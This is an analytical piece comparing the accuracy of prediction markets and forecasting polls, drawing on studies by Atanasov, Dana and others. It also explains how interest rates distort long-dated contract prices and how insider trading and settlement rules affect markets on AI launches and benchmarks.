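*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and others, 2017) reports an earlier experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to an order-book market or to prediction polls, in which people state probabilities alone or in teams. The experiment covered 261 events over two seasons and excluded superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The market was more accurate than the simple mean of the polls in both seasons. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and extremised the result (moved it closer to 0% or 100%). The polls' lead was largest at the start of long questions.

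In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) made a closer comparison by asking 535 traders in an order-book market to state a probability before each order. The market prices and the stated probabilities on 113 questions therefore came from the same people with the same information.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
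| Mean of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, extremised | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the price and the extremised forecast | 0.210 |

Most of the improvement came from dropping old forecasts and weighting by past accuracy, while extremising added little. The researchers had set the formula using other people's forecasts from an earlier year, so hindsight doesn't explain the improvement. The extremised forecast scored better than the market price, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.15). Averaging the extremised forecast with the price gave the same score but beat the price more consistently, on 85% of questions (p = 0.004). The stated beliefs therefore contained information that the price did not reflect.

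Atanasov and colleagues (2024) found that who took part affected accuracy more than whether they used a market or a poll. The study compared LMSR markets with team polls on 136 questions, weighting and extremising the poll forecasts.

| Forecasters | Market | Team polls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (404 traders, 430 in polls) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters (122 traders, 139 in polls) | 0.173 | 0.156 |

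Using superforecasters improved the score by about 0.045, more than four standard errors, while using polls improved it by 0.015, only 1.5 standard errors. The simple mean of just two teams of superforecasters (24 to 28 people) scored 0.176 on average, compared with 0.228 for the simple mean of the ordinary forecasters (lower is better). However, the researchers did not randomly assign superforecasters to markets or polls, and many chose which to join.

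Part of the polls' small lead came from extremising. When Atanasov and colleagues extremised the superforecasters' market prices by the same factor they had used for the superforecasters' polls (1.32), the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161. Dana and colleagues found no gain from extremising order-book prices, so a factor that suits one type of market may not suit another.

Strijbis and colleagues suspect that the earlier polls beat markets partly because organisers put more effort into motivating the teams and gave traders no financial incentive. They ran a real-money LMSR market on 55 geopolitical events in 2023 and 2024, with about 300 participants in each of three rounds. The market was well calibrated. A comparison with polls on other sites suggested that well-designed markets may be more accurate than polls, but the researchers call this analysis far from conclusive.

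Evidence on whether real money makes prediction markets more accurate is mixed. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) cites two studies that found no clear difference between real-money and play-money markets on sports, and one that found real-money markets more accurate on other events. Hypermind (2026) reports that its play-money market is about as accurate as Polymarket and Kalshi, two large real-money platforms, but it was assessing its own product.

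Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the result of its comparison with Polymarket. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared the company's superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 central-bank meetings. The superforecasters had the better average Brier score, 0.102 to Polymarket's 0.126. They also did better on 76% of 1,756 daily forecasts, but forecasts for the same meeting share one outcome, so the sample is closer to 25 independent observations than to 1,756.

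When forecasters have much the same information, markets and averaged forecasts may be about equally accurate. *Prediction Without Markets* found that the Las Vegas betting market predicted American football scores only 1% more accurately than a poll of fans. The experiments on geopolitics and interest rates don't show whether this also holds for AI, where company staff have private information.

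### Why long-dated prices mislead

Money in a contract can't earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a trader believes there is a 60% chance that AI will reach some milestone within nine years, and could earn 4% a year on savings. A "yes" contract that pays $1 is worth 60 cents to him at the end of the nine years. He would get the same amount by saving 42 cents now, so he pays at most 42 cents for it. By the same reasoning, he pays at most 28 cents for "no", so he buys it only if "yes" costs at least 72 cents. He therefore doesn't trade when "yes" costs between 42 and 72 cents.

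More generally, let d = 1/(1 + r)^T for interest rate r and T years. A trader who thinks the probability of "yes" is p buys "yes" when its price is below pd and buys "no" when the price of "yes" is above 1 − (1 − p)d. The gap between these two prices is 1 − d for any p.

| Years until the contract pays | Trader who believes 60% stays out between | Trader who believes 3% stays out between |
|---|---|---|
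| 1 | 58 and 62 cents | 3 and 7 cents |
| 9 | 42 and 72 cents | 2 and 32 cents |
| 24 | 23 and 84 cents | 1 and 62 cents |

If a few enthusiasts push the price of a nine-year contract to 30 cents, people who think the event has a 3% chance of happening have no reason to bet against them and hold the bet until it pays out. They would risk 70 cents on "no" for a 97% chance of $1, an average return of about 3.7% a year, when savings earn 4%. Someone might still bet "no" in the hope of selling at a profit within months, but they would then be forecasting other traders' behaviour.

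A platform can reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions. Paying the full 4% on each stake would close the gap, and paying 3% would shrink the nine-year gap from 30 cents to about 11 cents. Readers therefore need to know a platform's interest terms before treating a long-dated price as a probability. Strijbis and colleagues limited the problem by offering only contracts that settled within about eight months.

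Atanasov and colleagues suggest that even with play money, traders may prefer to bet on questions that will resolve soon. This could help explain why polls' lead over markets was largest at the start of long questions.

### AI contracts and insider trading

Contracts on AI product launches can settle within weeks, so traders lose little interest on the money they stake, but some traders may already know the outcome. OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED. The company did not name the employee or disclose the trades.

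Polymarket's trades are publicly traceable, although traders use pseudonyms. The analytics firm Unusual Whales identified 77 suspicious positions, held by 60 accounts, on events related to OpenAI. In the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts staked more than $309,000. After the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, another new account made over $16,000 by betting that he would return. This doesn't prove that insiders placed the bets, because an analyst who searches thousands of accounts afterwards will also find some that were just lucky.

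Insider trading can make a price more accurate. In a market, the contestant who already knew GPT-4's MMLU score could have profited by trading on it instead of skipping the question, which would have moved the price towards the correct answer. But the price may become more accurate only hours before an announcement, which is too late for most decisions. And nobody at an AI company knows whether AGI will exist in 2040 the way they might know next week's launch date.

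Insiders also make other people less willing to trade. Suppose the public evidence gives a launch a 50% chance, one trader in ten knows whether it will happen, and the rest are equally likely to buy "yes" or "no". When someone buys "yes", the launch then happens 55% of the time. Selling "yes" to these traders for less than 55 cents therefore loses money on average, as does buying it from them for more than 45 cents. If half the traders are insiders, these limits become 75 and 25 cents. Ordinary traders with useful but imperfect information may then stay out, as they do with long-dated contracts.

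Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Transparency makes suspicious trades easier to find, but it can't repay traders who have already lost money or stop an employee who can influence a launch date from betting on a delay.

The outcome of a benchmark contract also depends on which result the platform accepts. For example, the 2025 OSWorld score was corrected from 66.3% to 72.6%, which would have changed the outcome of a contract on whether it would reach 70% from "no" to "yes". The price of such a contract therefore combines forecasts of AI progress and of how the platform will settle the question.
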